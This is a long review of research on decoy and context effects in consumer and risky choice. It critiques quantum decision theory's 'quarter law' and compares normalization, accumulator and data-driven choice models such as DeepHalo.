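In a 1995 experiment by Dan Ariely and Thomas Wallsten, 40% of people preferred the better and more expensive of two microwave ovens. Yukalov and Sornette take this share as f, assume that a decoy draws attention to quality, and add 25 percentage points to predict 65%. The observed share with the decoy was 61%, not counting people who chose the decoy. Yukalov and Sornette's other example is a 2015 experiment in which 80 female frogs chose between the calls of two males. Without a decoy, 35% preferred the call with the lower frequency. With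 a decoy, the predicted and observed shares were both 60%.

Both predictions are close, but the same rule can be tested on other decoy experiments. The shares in the table either exclude people who chose the decoy or come from experiments where hardly anyone chose it.

| Choice | Target's share without decoy | Predicted with decoy | Observed with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave ovens | 40% | 65% | 61% |
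| Frog calls | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| Car with a range decoy, 1982 | 44% | 69% | 66% |
| Olive oil, big bottle | 42.5% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| Ventilator, clinicians | 37% | 62% | 45% |
| Gambles, odds as numbers | 14% | 39% | 28% |
| Gambles, odds on a wheel | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Arrow signs | 40.3% | 65.3% | 31.5% |

The quarter law fits some of the strongest demonstrations but greatly overestimates the effect in the rest. It predicts a gain of 25 points wherever the decoy is, but in the 1982 experiment as a whole, the average gain was only nine points and depended on the decoy's position.

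The equations do not determine which option gains. Yukalov and Sornette choose the sign of q by reasoning about what the decoy makes people notice. For the arrow signs, where the decoy hurt the target, they could have made q negative, but only after seeing the result.

They also treat the choice without a decoy as purely rational, so q is zero and the observed share equals f. But when they and their colleagues apply the theory to gambles, which also involve two options and no decoy, they expect q to average 0.25. The theory has no rule for when attraction affects a choice between two options.

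If 80% of people already choose the target, adding 25 points gives 105%. Yukalov and Sornette note that q has to lie between −f and 1 − f, but leave a formula that respects these limits to later work. Sets of three options can also produce impossible probabilities. The paper gives typical attraction factors of 3/8, 0 and −3/8 for three options. If the options are equally useful, each has a utility factor of 1/3, so the least attractive one has a probability of 1/3 − 3/8, or about −4%. For decoys, the paper uses the two-option values instead, on the grounds that nobody seriously considers choosing the decoy.

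### A quarter or a half?

The quarter law rests on the assumption that we know only that q lies between −1 and 1, so every value in that range is equally likely. But values drawn uniformly from that range are on average 0.5 away from zero, not the law's 0.25.

The error comes from the distribution that Yukalov and Sornette use to describe the attraction factors:

φ(x) = (1/N) × sum of [δ(x − qₙ) + δ(x + qₙ)]

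N is the number of options, and each δ is an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. Every option contributes two spikes, one at q and one at −q, so the total area between −1 and 1 is 2, but the paper sets it to 1. A uniform distribution then has a height of 1/2 instead of 1, and the average size of q, which is the integral of xφ(x) from 0 to 1, is 1/4 instead of 1/2. With an average of 1/2, the theory would predict 90% for the microwave oven and 85% for the frog call.

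Other derivations do not solve the problem. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, also spreads q over the range from −1 to 1 and arrives at 1/4. In *Quantum Decision Theory in Simple Risky Choices*, Favre, Wittwer and colleagues use a distribution with the correct area and integrate over its positive half, which gives 1/4. But positive values have only a 1/2 probability, so their average is 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2 again. They add that several other distributions lead to the same law, but in all of these the size of q is spread symmetrically around 1/2, so its average is also 1/2.

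A narrower range for q gives an average size of 0.25 in one case, when f is 0.5 and q is drawn evenly between its limits of −0.5 and 0.5. For the microwave oven, however, a positive q could be anything from 0 to 0.6, so its average would be 0.3 and the predicted share 70%. For the frogs, the predicted share would be about 68%. Spreading q evenly between its limits also amounts to assuming that every choice share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and that assumption does not come from quantum theory.

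### Tests on gambles

The number 0.25 could still be a good rule of thumb, even without a valid derivation. The main tests have used gambles. They are not independent, because Sornette took part in all three described here and Yukalov in two.

Favre and colleagues analysed 200 choices by each of 27 people between a chance of winning 50 Swiss francs and a smaller sum for certain. The average size of q was 0.17 when they pooled everyone's choices and 0.21 when they averaged each person's choices first. Both averages had a standard error of 0.01, so they are eight and four standard errors below the predicted 0.25. Favre and colleagues still report good agreement at the group level because 0.25 lies within one or two standard deviations. But a standard deviation measures how much q varied, not how precisely the experiment measured its average. The researchers suggest that the gap arose because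 the participants were not typical of people in general, and they acknowledge that the law fits poorly for most of the individuals whose results they plot.

The theory did better on the direction of the effect. One of its rules makes a gamble less attractive than a sure sum of about equal average value. In 224 choices of this kind, people took the gamble 21% of the time, which gives a q of −0.29. But ordinary risk aversion predicts the same direction.

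Even an average near 0.25 would not be evidence of interference, because someone who always takes the option with the higher average value could produce it too. When f is 0.7, this person chooses the option every time, so q is 0.3, and when f is 0.9, q is 0.1. If f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average size of q is exactly 0.25. Favre and colleagues excluded cases in which people always or never took the gamble, so perfect consistency does not fully explain their averages, but nearly consistent people would give similar values.

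Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, dropped the quarter law and fitted the attraction factor q to data. Their 142 participants chose one gamble from each of 91 pairs, then did so again about two weeks later. The researchers calculated the utility factor f from a version of prospect theory that allows some randomness in choice. They modelled q as a curve that depended mainly on large losses, and limited its size to the smaller of f and 1 − f, which kept every probability between 0 and 1. They fitted the model with and without q to the first round of choices, then used each version to predict each person's choices in the second. Prospect theory alone predicted 73% correctly, and adding q raised this to 74%.

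Most of the improvement came from gambles with large losses, and a classical model could include the same extra aversion to them. Kovalenko and colleagues note that readers can follow the main part of their paper without quantum theory. They also tested the idea that choice is inherently random. If a share p of people choose one gamble because each person picks it at random with probability p, a share 2p(1 − p) should switch in the second round. This prediction matched the general pattern but overestimated the switching. A model with two groups of people with different tendencies fitted much better. The result supports randomness in choice, but random utility models also include it.

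Ferro, Kovalenko and Sornette (2021), in *Estimation and Comparison Between Rank-Dependent Expected Utility, Cumulative Prospect Theory*, also report that an attraction factor improved two classical theories when they fitted everyone's choices together. But individuals differed considerably, and the theory that did best for the group was not the one that described the most people.

### Preferences that form at the moment of choice

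Researchers have used a different quantum model for framing. Economists often follow John Harsanyi in assuming that each person has a fixed type, which they know and which determines what they choose. Lambert Mogiliansky, Zamir and Zwirn (2018), in *Type Indeterminacy*, propose that a person can instead be in a mixture of types, called a superposition, and that choosing resolves the mixture into one type. The mixture works like the arrow in the models of question order, with an axis for each type, so one choice can change the next if the two are incompatible.

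Their example is an experiment by the psychologist Leon Festinger, in which people did a very boring task and were then offered $1 to recommend it to someone else. People who accepted the offer later said they had enjoyed the task. The usual explanation is that they changed their minds to feel better about lying. In the quantum model, the decision to lie changed their state, and their attitude to the task became definite only when someone asked them about it.

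Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues likewise treat framing as something that changes people's state before they choose. The simplest version of the model fits the disease problem's 72% and 22% if the arrow is 32 degrees from the "sure programme" axis when the text describes lives saved and 62 degrees when it describes deaths. But other angles would fit any other pair of percentages, including the same two swapped, whereas prospect theory at least predicts which frame will favour the sure programme.

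Zwirn (2024) shows in *Quantum Decision Theory* that the quantum model gives the same probabilities as a classical one when people make only a single choice. The predictions can differ only when people make at least two incompatible choices. Zwirn proposes a test in which one group answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether they are altruistic, and then plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, while another group plays without answering the question. Suppose 60% answer yes and half of them cooperate, while 20% of those who answer no cooperate. The first group's cooperation rate is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38%. If everyone's preferences were settled in advance and answering left them unchanged, the second group's rate should also be 38%.

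The experiment is still only a proposal. Zwirn would count a different rate as evidence for superposition, but the difference could also arise because a question about altruism makes people think about altruism before they play. Classical models can reproduce such data too if each answer can disturb the person's state of mind, as Tull and Ozawa proved.

### Train times and fares

Neither of these theories uses the options' attributes in enough detail to predict what happens when a price changes. Hancock, Broekaert and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum probability*, built models that do, and fitted them to three sets of choices between journeys. In their more successful version, the amplitude model, the support for each journey is a constant plus its weighted advantages over the others in time, cost and so on. Squaring the support gives the probability. For two journeys,

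P(1) = (c₁ + d)² / [(c₁ + d)² + (c₂ − d)²]

where c₁ and c₂ are the constants and d is the total advantage of journey 1. The squares can have odd results. If both constants are 1, an advantage of 0.5 gives journey 1 a probability of 90% and an advantage of 1 gives it 100%, but an advantage of 2 brings it back down to 90%. Versions in which large differences count for less are less likely to run into this problem, and they also fitted the data better.

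The table compares the best basic version of each model by log-likelihood, where a number closer to zero means a better fit. The amplitude models in the table have as many adjustable parameters as the utility models, which are the standard approach in transport research.

| Data | Utility model | Decision field theory | Amplitude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss journeys | −1,631 | −1,571 | −1,569 |
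| British choices between time and cost | −8,937 | −8,982 | −8,791 |
| British choices of best and worst journey | −5,668 | −5,649 | −5,661 |

The amplitude model fits better than the utility model in all three cases, though only slightly in the last. Decision field theory, which has no quantum element, does about as well on the Swiss data and better on the last dataset. These comparisons involve no interference between successive questions, so the amplitude model's advantage comes from the form of its formula, which a classical theory could adopt.

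Hancock and colleagues used a more distinctly quantum feature to model layout. In the British data on time and cost, the cheaper journey could appear first or second, and cost could be listed above or below time. The researchers rotated the arrow by one angle for each switch in order, instead of estimating new weights for each of the four layouts, and they report that such rotations capture the effects of order efficiently. The rotations describe compactly how layout changes choices, but the angles are estimated from the data. The models also cannot be used to calculate how much travellers would pay to save time, which is a main purpose of transport studies.

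Two of the datasets offered two journeys at a time and the third always offered three, so none of them shows what happens when a decoy is added to an existing pair. There also seems to be no quantum account of the compromise effect or the similarity effect. The work on similarity that Pothos and Busemeyer review concerns how people represent the similarity between things, not how a near-copy takes buyers from an existing product.

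The formula p = f + q can describe either effect, because q is whatever remains after subtracting f. If three laptops are equally good but their shares are 50%, 25% and 25% because two are nearly identical, the attraction factors (q) are 0.17, −0.08 and −0.08. Quantum decision theory does not predict these values, and they do not match the evenly spaced ones it gives for three options.

### Context dependence and contextuality

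Physicists use "contextuality" for something stricter than a change of behaviour between contexts. Ghose (2025), in *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing*, separates it from direct influence, where a change of context makes an answer to a question more or less frequent. A decoy that raises B's share is a direct influence, and so is a question about Clinton that changes how many people call Gore honest.

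Contextuality can occur without any such change. Suppose an interviewer asks each person two of three yes-or-no questions. Whichever two are asked, each gets a yes half the time, and a person's two answers always differ. The share of yes answers to a question doesn't depend on which other question is asked, so there is no direct influence. But people cannot have had fixed answers to all three questions, because at least two of any three yes-or-no answers must be the same.

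Human data almost always contain direct influence, which makes physicists' usual tests unsuitable. Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala developed the Contextuality-by-Default theory to deal with this. As Ghose explains, it treats the same question in two contexts as two separate variables and matches them as closely as their different frequencies allow. The data are contextual only if no single classical distribution can keep that match and reproduce the results in every context.

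By this standard, the best-known success of quantum cognition does not show contextuality. When people answer two yes-or-no questions in both orders and the QQ equality holds, a suitable classical distribution always exists. The Clinton and Gore poll therefore shows only context dependence.

Víctor Cervantes and Dzhafarov reported a positive result in 2018 after asking people to choose one of two characters from Hans Christian Andersen's *The Snow Queen* and one of two traits, such as kind or evil, so that the pair fitted the story. The options offered directly influenced the choices, but the data remained contextual after allowing for that influence. However, the instructions and the plot largely dictated which pairs were acceptable. The experiment shows that human choices can have this mathematical structure. It does not show that the participants' preferences were indefinite, and it did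 not involve decoys or frames.

### Artificial intelligence with emotions

Some proponents want to use these ideas in artificial intelligence. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (Yukalov, 2023) proposes systems that imitate human decisions by again adding a utility factor, which represents an option's usefulness, to an attraction factor, which represents its emotional appeal. Systems in a network would exchange information and revise their choices over several rounds.

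The proposal does not need quantum computers or even quantum mathematics. Yukalov regards the brain as a classical object and its likeness to quantum measurement as a formal analogy that helps to develop rules, which can then be stated in classical terms. The review also lists objections to quantum models of the mind, including that they contain many quantities nobody knows how to measure and that no purely quantum model has predicted a number. The second objection is too strong, because the QQ equality predicts that a particular difference will be zero.

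A system that imitates people would still need to know which option a person will find more attractive, and by how much. With quantum decision theory, the modeller must decide which option a decoy favours, and the theory's standard effect of 25 percentage points is wrong for many decoys.

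## Which models predict choices they were not fitted to?

Several models reproduce the attraction, compromise and similarity effects but differ on what causes them. *Establishing the laws of preferential choice behavior* (2021) counted more than 150 mathematical and computational models of choice published before 2018, though most cover only choices between two options.

Reproducing the three effects does little to distinguish between models. As Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, a typical experiment puts one decoy of each kind next to each of two targets, which yields only six choice shares. Most models have several adjustable settings, so models with quite different mechanisms can match six numbers. Researchers also choose where to place each decoy, and a model that fails with one placement may succeed with another.

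In an experiment on mouthwash, light bulbs and other products, Noguchi and Stewart fitted three models to the choices of the same 353 people: decision by sampling, which counts wins; decision field theory, which relies on inhibition; and the ballistic accumulator, which weights differences. The models did about equally well, so their fits give little basis for choosing between these mechanisms. Some newer models have been tested even less. *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (2026) proposes that people weigh each option's gains against its losses and tolerate only a limited imbalance. The model produces context-dependent reversals in simulations but has yet to be compared with human choices.

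Harder tests measure how well a model predicts choices left out of the fitting, the effects of decoys in unusual positions, or how long decisions take.

### A map of decoys

Dumbalska and colleagues tested decoys at almost every combination of house quality and rent. Participants first looked at photographs of 250 houses, twice each, and guessed the monthly rent. These guesses measured how good each person thought each house was. In later sessions, participants saw three of the houses at a time with new rents and ranked them by value for money. They earned a bonus for rankings that agreed with their earlier guesses.

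Two of the three houses were always the targets: house A, which was modest and cheap, and house B, which was better and more expensive. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice*, a longer account of the same experiment, gives their positions. When each participant's houses are sorted into ten levels of quality and ten of cheapness, A is at level 3 for quality and 8 for cheapness, and B is the reverse. The third house could come from any of the 100 combinations, including ones better than both targets. Participants ranked all three houses, so the researchers could compare A with B even when the third house came first. Each session had 530 trials, and the analysis covered 189 people.

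Participants ranked B above A about 70% of the time, even though the two were equally good value by their own guesses. Decoys shifted this share by about three to five percentage points. A house that was worse than one target on both attributes helped that target (the attraction effect), and one that was better on both hurt it by a similar amount. The compromise effect also appeared, but the similarity effect was absent on average, and only 22% of participants showed all three effects in the expected direction. The pattern of effects was much the same for fast and slow decisions, which doesn't fit the evidence that the attraction effect needs time to develop.

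People with a stronger attraction effect tended to have a stronger compromise effect (a correlation of 0.72) and a weaker similarity effect (−0.46). Dumbalska and colleagues also broke the participants' maps down into separate patterns, and one pattern accounted for about 95% of the variation. They take this as a sign that decoy effects have one cause. But the lean towards B appeared wherever the decoy was, and it was much larger than any decoy's effect. Unless the analysis removed that lean first, the main pattern may mostly describe how much each person liked B, so the correlations are better evidence for a common cause.

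### An S-shaped scale

The model that Dumbalska and colleagues prefer, adaptive gain, is a form of normalization. It passes each rating x through an S-shaped curve centred near the average of the options:

u(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − average − c)/s))

Here s sets the slope of the curve and c moves its midpoint. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, so it exaggerates differences between ratings near the average and shrinks differences between ratings far from it. An option's value is the weighted sum of its results on the two attributes.

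The table shows the formula's values for laptops A (40, 60) and B (60, 40) with each of the three added laptops, using equal weights and a slope of 10. Each cell gives A's value and then B's.

| Midpoint shift c | With D (55, 35) | With E (80, 20) | With N (62, 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.22, 1.29: attraction | 1.11, 1.24: compromise | 1.16, 1.23: similarity reversed |
| 0 | 1.06, 1.07: attraction | 1.00, 1.00: tie | 1.00, 1.00: tie |
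| +5 | 0.89, 0.85: attraction reversed | 0.89, 0.76: compromise reversed | 0.84, 0.77: similarity |

With E or N on offer, every laptop is as far above the average on one attribute as it is below on the other. A negative c favours laptops close to the average, and a positive c favours laptops far from it. B is closer to the average than A in both sets, so B either gains in both or loses in both. No shared value of c can therefore produce both the compromise and similarity effects, which fits the negative correlation between them. The full model is more flexible because c and the weights can differ between attributes.

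Simulations of the model also suggested that people with a positive compromise effect would be helped more by inferior decoys than hurt by superior ones, a link that earlier studies had not examined. The participants' data showed this link, with a correlation of 0.57, although part of it reflects the known correlation between the compromise and attraction effects.

Dumbalska and colleagues fitted each model to half of the trials and scored its predictions for the other half. Adaptive gain predicted choices clearly better than range normalization and two simple versions of divisive normalization. It did no better than a version of divisive normalization that first raises each rating to a power, which performed about as well as pairwise normalization. So even a map with 100 decoy positions cannot show whether people compare each option with an average or with one rival at a time. They left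 out evidence accumulation models because the ranking task gave no usable decision times.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) explains the influence of a decoy's position differently. In this theory, people are unsure what options are worth, and some pairs are easier to compare than others. A buyer can easily see that B is better than D but finds it hard to compare either with A. Knowing that B is not the worst laptop makes B the better guess, even if D is sold out. The theory links the size of the effect to how hard each comparison is, and it predicts documented decoy patterns that earlier models of context effects cannot capture. No one has yet tested it against the normalization models on the map of houses.

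### Testing mechanisms and decision times

Competing models usually differ in several ways at once, so when one performs better, it is unclear which difference is responsible. Turner, Schley and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Competing theories of multialternative, multiattribute preferential choice*. They first fitted four existing models to two experiments, one on consumer goods and one on perceptual judgments. They then built one model containing all the models' mechanisms, such as inhibition, leakage and loss aversion, and tested every combination of them.

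Inhibition between options, loss aversion and comparison of options one attribute at a time all improved the model's performance. The last result agrees with Mezzadri and Woodford, who conclude that many studies of choice favour comparison by attribute over theories in which people first value each option separately. Turner and colleagues also criticise replacing complex models with simpler ones because the simpler ones are easier to calculate. Their results give some support to inhibition and loss aversion, which critics had rejected as implausible. But a mechanism can improve the fit because it has the same effect as a different process. Extra weight on disadvantages, for instance, could come from loss aversion or from paying more attention to an option's weak points.

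Decision times can distinguish models that predict the same choices. Suppose a decoy raises laptop B's share of choices over laptop A. In a model where the options race to be chosen, the decoy could do this by speeding up B or by slowing down A. The shares might be identical, but decisions would be faster in the first case and slower in the second. *Response-time data provide critical constraints on dynamic models* (2019) applied this idea to data from 12 experiments. It compared decision field theory, the leaky competing accumulator, the ballistic accumulator and the associative accumulation model, in which options draw attention to the attributes they are strong on. For some datasets, choices alone could not settle which model was best, and decision times were critical for telling the models apart.

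The ballistic accumulator's main advantage is that it makes decision times easy to calculate, but Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022) found that it could not account for choices and decision times together. It did worst on the repulsion effect. *Fast Then Slow* reports that, in tasks with an objectively best answer, the attraction effect first grew and then shrank as people had more time. The original model does not produce this pattern, which would reconcile earlier findings that time pressure and careful thought both weaken the effect. The study explained the decline by extending the model to let people revise an initial choice. It also found only a very small similarity effect and a reversed compromise effect.

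Accumulation models can also predict choices better than the standard models of economics. The psychologist Nicolas Berkowitsch compared decision field theory with two common random utility models, the logit and the probit. When context effects were likely, decision field theory described and predicted choices better than either. In another experiment, people's earlier choices influenced their later ones even when the instructions stressed that each choice was separate, which decision field theory cannot explain.

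### What ranks cannot do

It helps to know which results a model rules out, because a model that can fit any result explains little. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) provides a clear example. In its additive rule, an option earns points for its rank on each attribute. With three options, the best gets 3 points, the next gets 2 and the worst gets 1. The rule averages these points across attributes, weighting each attribute by the attention it receives.

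Suppose speed has an attention weight of 0.6 and battery life 0.8. When only A and B are on offer, the rule predicts that 37% of buyers choose A, 33% choose B and the rest buy nothing. D ranks second on speed and last on battery life. Adding it changes the shares to 25% for A, 28% for B and 17% for D, so B overtakes A. This reversal occurs whenever speed's attention weight is less than battery life's but more than half of it. The reversal violates IIA, but B's share still falls from 33% to 28%, and D attracts far more buyers than most real decoys do.

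The rule cannot make a middle option the most popular. With E on offer, B ranks second on both attributes. B beats A only if speed gets more attention than battery life, and it beats E only if battery life gets more attention than speed. Basu Mallik and colleagues conclude that the rule cannot produce the compromise effect. They also study a multiplicative rule that rewards only first place. It produces neither effect as long as the attributes under consideration stay the same.

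The proof depends on a strict definition of the compromise effect, in which the middle option must become the most common choice. Simonson's prediction was about the middle option's relative share, which the additive rule can raise. If the weights are 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for battery life, adding E raises B's share among buyers of A or B from 40% to 43%.

Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest that applying a curve to the ranks could allow a true compromise effect. With equal attention to each attribute and square roots in place of the points, B would score 2.83 and each extreme 2.73. But N is also the fastest laptop with the shortest battery life, so it gives A and B the same ranks as E does. A rule that uses only ranks must therefore treat a near-copy just like an extreme option. If B gains on A when the shop adds E, it must gain equally when the shop adds N, which reverses the similarity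 effect. A model must use some information about distance to produce both effects.

### Learning influences from choices

Another approach is to skip the psychology and estimate how options affect one another directly from records of choices. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) do this in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* with the context-dependent utility model. The probability of choosing x from a set C is

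P(x | C) = exp(sum of u_xz over the other options z in C) / (the same expression summed over every option in C)

where u_xz is the influence of option z on the appeal of x. If all options in a set have the same influence on x as on its rivals, the model reduces to Luce's rule. Suppose A and B split buyers evenly and adding D changes the shares to 40% for A, 58% for B and 2% for D. D's influence on B must then exceed its influence on A by ln(58/40), or 0.37. The model assumes that this difference stays at 0.37 in larger sets, whatever else the shop sells.

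That assumption keeps the number of adjustable parameters manageable. For 20 options, the pairwise model has 379, compared with 19 for Luce's rule and more than nine million for a model with no restrictions. Seshadri and colleagues reduce the number further by describing each option with two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects other options and one for how they affect it.

Seshadri and colleagues note that their model can produce the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. With only three options, however, it can produce any pattern of choice shares, because it has five adjustable numbers and the shares from the three possible pairs and the full set also contain five independent numbers. It could fit the reverse of every known effect just as well, so its assumption can be tested only with at least four options. They also prove that choices from sets of a single size cannot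 determine the influences, so the many experiments that show people only sets of three cannot determine them.

Seshadri and colleagues tested the pairwise model on surveys of 5,029 commutes and 3,157 shopping trips around San Francisco. They found that the choices violated IIA (p = 10⁻⁷). On the fifth of the data they had held back, the model predicted people's means of transport better than Luce's rule did. It also predicted better than mixtures of several Luce models, which allow for groups with different tastes.

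### DeepHalo

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go beyond pairs in *DeepHalo*, a neural network that splits the appeal of option j in set S into parts:

u_j(S) = v_j + sum of v_j(k) + sum of v_j(k, l) + …

The first part is the option's own appeal. The second adds the influence of each other option individually, which Zhang and colleagues call a first-order effect and Seshadri and colleagues call second-order. Later parts add the joint influences of two other options, then three, and so on. Each layer of the basic network combines a summary of the whole set with the description of each option and adds one more order of influence. Researchers can therefore limit the complexity of these influences by limiting the number of layers.

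The table shows how well four models predicted choices held back from the fitting. Each figure is the average probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the option people chose, calculated from the published scores.

| Data | Luce's rule (logit) | Ordinary neural network | Pairwise model | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 46.1% | 47.1% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| San Francisco shopping trips | 17.8% | 21.2% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
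| San Francisco commutes | 38.7% | 44.4% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

DeepHalo did best on all three, but only slightly better than the ordinary neural network. On these data, the ordinary network must also be accounting for context effects, although Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't. The data identify options only by name, and a model that gives each named option a fixed appeal is Luce's rule, so the network can beat that rule only by using the rest of the set. The table therefore shows that context matters for prediction, but gives only weak evidence that DeepHalo's way of handling it is better. DeepHalo's clearer advantage is that researchers can see which options influence which.

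For the shopping trips, the influences of single options and pairs were enough to model the choices. Adding the influences of all larger sets of options improved the fit by less than 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also used two larger datasets that describe the options' attributes. For about 81,000 journeys in London, the average probability was 42.1% for the logit model, 50.5% for the best model that ignores context and 52.6% for DeepHalo. On the original scale, about four-fifths of the improvement over the logit came from using the attributes more flexibly, and the rest could come from context. For about 276,000 hotel searches on Expedia, each share was about half.

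### Prediction and explanation

Better predictions do not show that the options changed anyone's preferences, because the travellers' options were not assigned at random. A commuter without a car may be unable to drive to work and may also view buses differently from a car owner. A model could then estimate that having the option to drive makes buses less appealing, when the difference is actually between the people who can drive and those who cannot. Mixtures of tastes allow people to differ, but do not allow their tastes to be linked to the options they have. If the city gave everyone access to a car, the model's forecast could be wrong even though it had predicted the survey choices well.

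The pairwise model also cannot predict how a new laptop would affect choices, because it has no estimates of that laptop's influence. Models based on attributes can make a prediction for any speed and battery rating, and so can DeepHalo when it has the attributes. But DeepHalo's tests used ordinary travel and hotel choices, with no deliberately added decoys. Psychological models have predicted the effects of such decoys, but mostly in experiments with two attributes and three options, and it is unclear how well they would predict choices from a page of 38 hotels.

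None of these comparisons included a quantum model, and the quarter law, which needs no fitting, overestimates most decoy effects. The amplitude model that Hancock and colleagues applied to travel choices is better suited to a fair test because it calculates a probability for each option from its attributes. Researchers could fit it to half of the house rankings and score it on the other half, as Dumbalska and colleagues did with the normalization models.

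## Are context effects mistakes?

A model can predict that laptop D will move buyers from A to B without showing whether those buyers are making a mistake. Tversky and Simonson thought they were, and wrote in 1993 that people "err by complicating rather than by simplifying the task". One argument for this view is that no fixed ranking of the options can produce a full reversal.

Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, give the example of a video game whose PC version is cheaper than the console version but less enjoyable. A shopper buys the PC version when the third option is a phone version that costs the same as the PC version but is less enjoyable. The same shopper buys the console version when the third option is a tablet version that is as enjoyable as the console version but costs more. The shopper should buy the console version both times if the extra enjoyment is worth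 the extra money, and the PC version both times if it isn't. Someone who finds the two equally good could buy either, but that doesn't explain why the choice depends on the third option. Hao and Lewis call this a choice reversal rather than a preference reversal, because an experiment records only what people choose.

Reversals also let whoever writes the menu influence what people choose. A shop that earns more on the console version can add the tablet version and sell more consoles. Castillo (2017) notes in *The attraction effect and its explanations* that firms could steer buyers of insurance and financial products in the same way.

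### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that a person accepts one by one, ending up with what they had at the start but less money. To build one from decoys, suppose that the buyer owns A and that laptop F, at (35, 55), is a decoy for A, just as D is a decoy for B.

1. The seller offers to exchange A for either B or D, for a fee of $5. Next to D, B looks better than A, so the buyer pays and takes B.
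2. The seller removes D and offers to exchange B for either A or F, again for $5. Next to F, A looks better than B, so the buyer pays and takes A.
3. The buyer now owns A again and is $10 poorer. The seller brings back D and starts again.

This requires more than a choice reversal. The decoy has to make the other laptop seem better by more than the fee, and a switch between two equally good laptops doesn't show that it does. The buyer also has to treat the laptop they own like any other option, whereas most people in Knetsch's experiment refused to swap what they already had. Finally, the buyer has to consider each offer by itself, because anyone who foresees the second trade, or remembers paying to get rid of A, can refuse.

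The money pump also works only if the buyer responds to decoys reliably. Hao and Lewis report that in a 1991 experiment on gambles by Douglas Wedell, people chose the target in both versions of a problem only about 15% to 20% of the time. A seller could complete a round of trades that often if the trades were free, and some of those reversals were probably due to chance. The pump shows how inconsistent choices could cost people money, but it is poor evidence that they do. Ordinary steering is a more realistic worry, because a seller who adds a decoy to sell a more profitable product needs only one purchase.

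### What buyers can learn from a menu

A shopper may have good reason to let the menu affect their choice. *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (Wernerfelt, 1995) describes a fully rational buyer who uses the products on the market to work out what they want. As *Extending Compromise Effect Models* explains, this buyer is unsure how much they value a particular level of an attribute, but has a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's.

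For example, a shopper may not know whether a speed of 60 is enough, but may know that they use a computer much as most people do. If manufacturers design laptops for the whole range of customers, a medium speed is a sensible guess. With only A and B on offer, neither is in the middle, but when the very fast laptop E appears, B becomes the middle option and the shopper has a reason to prefer it.

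*Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) adds firms that know customers reason in this way. Both the compromise effect and choice overload, in which a long list of options puts people off buying, can then occur in a market equilibrium, where every firm and customer responds sensibly to the others. But firms also have a reason to change what customers infer. In the model, a firm may introduce a premium loss leader, an expensive product of needlessly high quality that it doesn't expect to profit from directly. Customers who reason well can therefore still face a menu designed to influence them.

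Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, measured how much of the effect comes from such reasoning. They ran a standard context-effect experiment and asked participants where they thought the available products lay on a scale of price and quality. They used these answers to calculate the effect that inference alone would produce. This predicted effect was two-thirds of the average effect they observed, and it explained about half of the variation between product categories.

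Those figures apply to the products in that experiment, and inferences about a market can't fully explain context effects elsewhere. Hao and Lewis first repeated Wedell's experiment on gambles, with 150 students. They then used the same numbers to describe rescue plans after a natural disaster, and found nearly the same pattern of reversals. People can't learn what other customers want from a third rescue plan. Information about a market, like the information people draw from a speaker's wording, can justify some context effects but not others.

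### When the order of the options is evidence

In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) defend context effects without relying on markets. People can't calculate exactly how good each option is, but they can often see which option is better on a given attribute. Howes and colleagues argue that a person who wants the best option should use both their inexact calculations and these comparisons.

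In the simplest example, a person knows nothing about A, B and D except that B is better than D. Three of the six possible rankings put B above D: B-A-D, B-D-A and A-B-D. The first two also put B above A. If all six rankings were equally likely to begin with, learning that B beats D raises the probability that B beats A from 1/2 to 2/3.

The order on each attribute can be even more informative. Suppose a buyer can see how laptops rank on speed and battery life but can't read the ratings, which are independent for the two attributes and spread evenly from 0 to 100. Among three random ratings, the lowest is 25 on average, the middle one 50 and the highest 75. With only two, the averages are 33 and 67. The table adds up the average speed and battery ratings the buyer should expect from the order alone.

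| Laptops on offer | A | B | Third laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 33 + 67 = 100 | 67 + 33 = 100 | – |
| With D | 25 + 75 = 100 | 75 + 50 = 125 | 50 + 25 = 75 |
| With E | 25 + 75 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 75 + 25 = 100 |

With D on offer, B is two places ahead of A on speed and only one behind on battery life. Under these assumptions, B has the higher total in 80% of such menus. With E on offer, all three options tie if the buyer adds the ratings. If the buyer multiplies them, as one multiplies a gamble's odds by its prize to find the average winnings, B scores 50 × 50 = 2,500 and each extreme scores 25 × 75 = 1,875, so the middle option is the best guess.

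Now suppose the buyer uses the ratings to estimate, with some error, that A totals 105 and B totals 100. A buyer who trusts this calculation and the order equally averages them, which gives A 102.5 and B 112.5, and chooses B. A buyer who gives the calculation 90% of the weight gets 104.5 for A and 102.5 for B, and chooses A. The decoy matters less as the calculation becomes more reliable, and someone who could calculate perfectly would ignore it.

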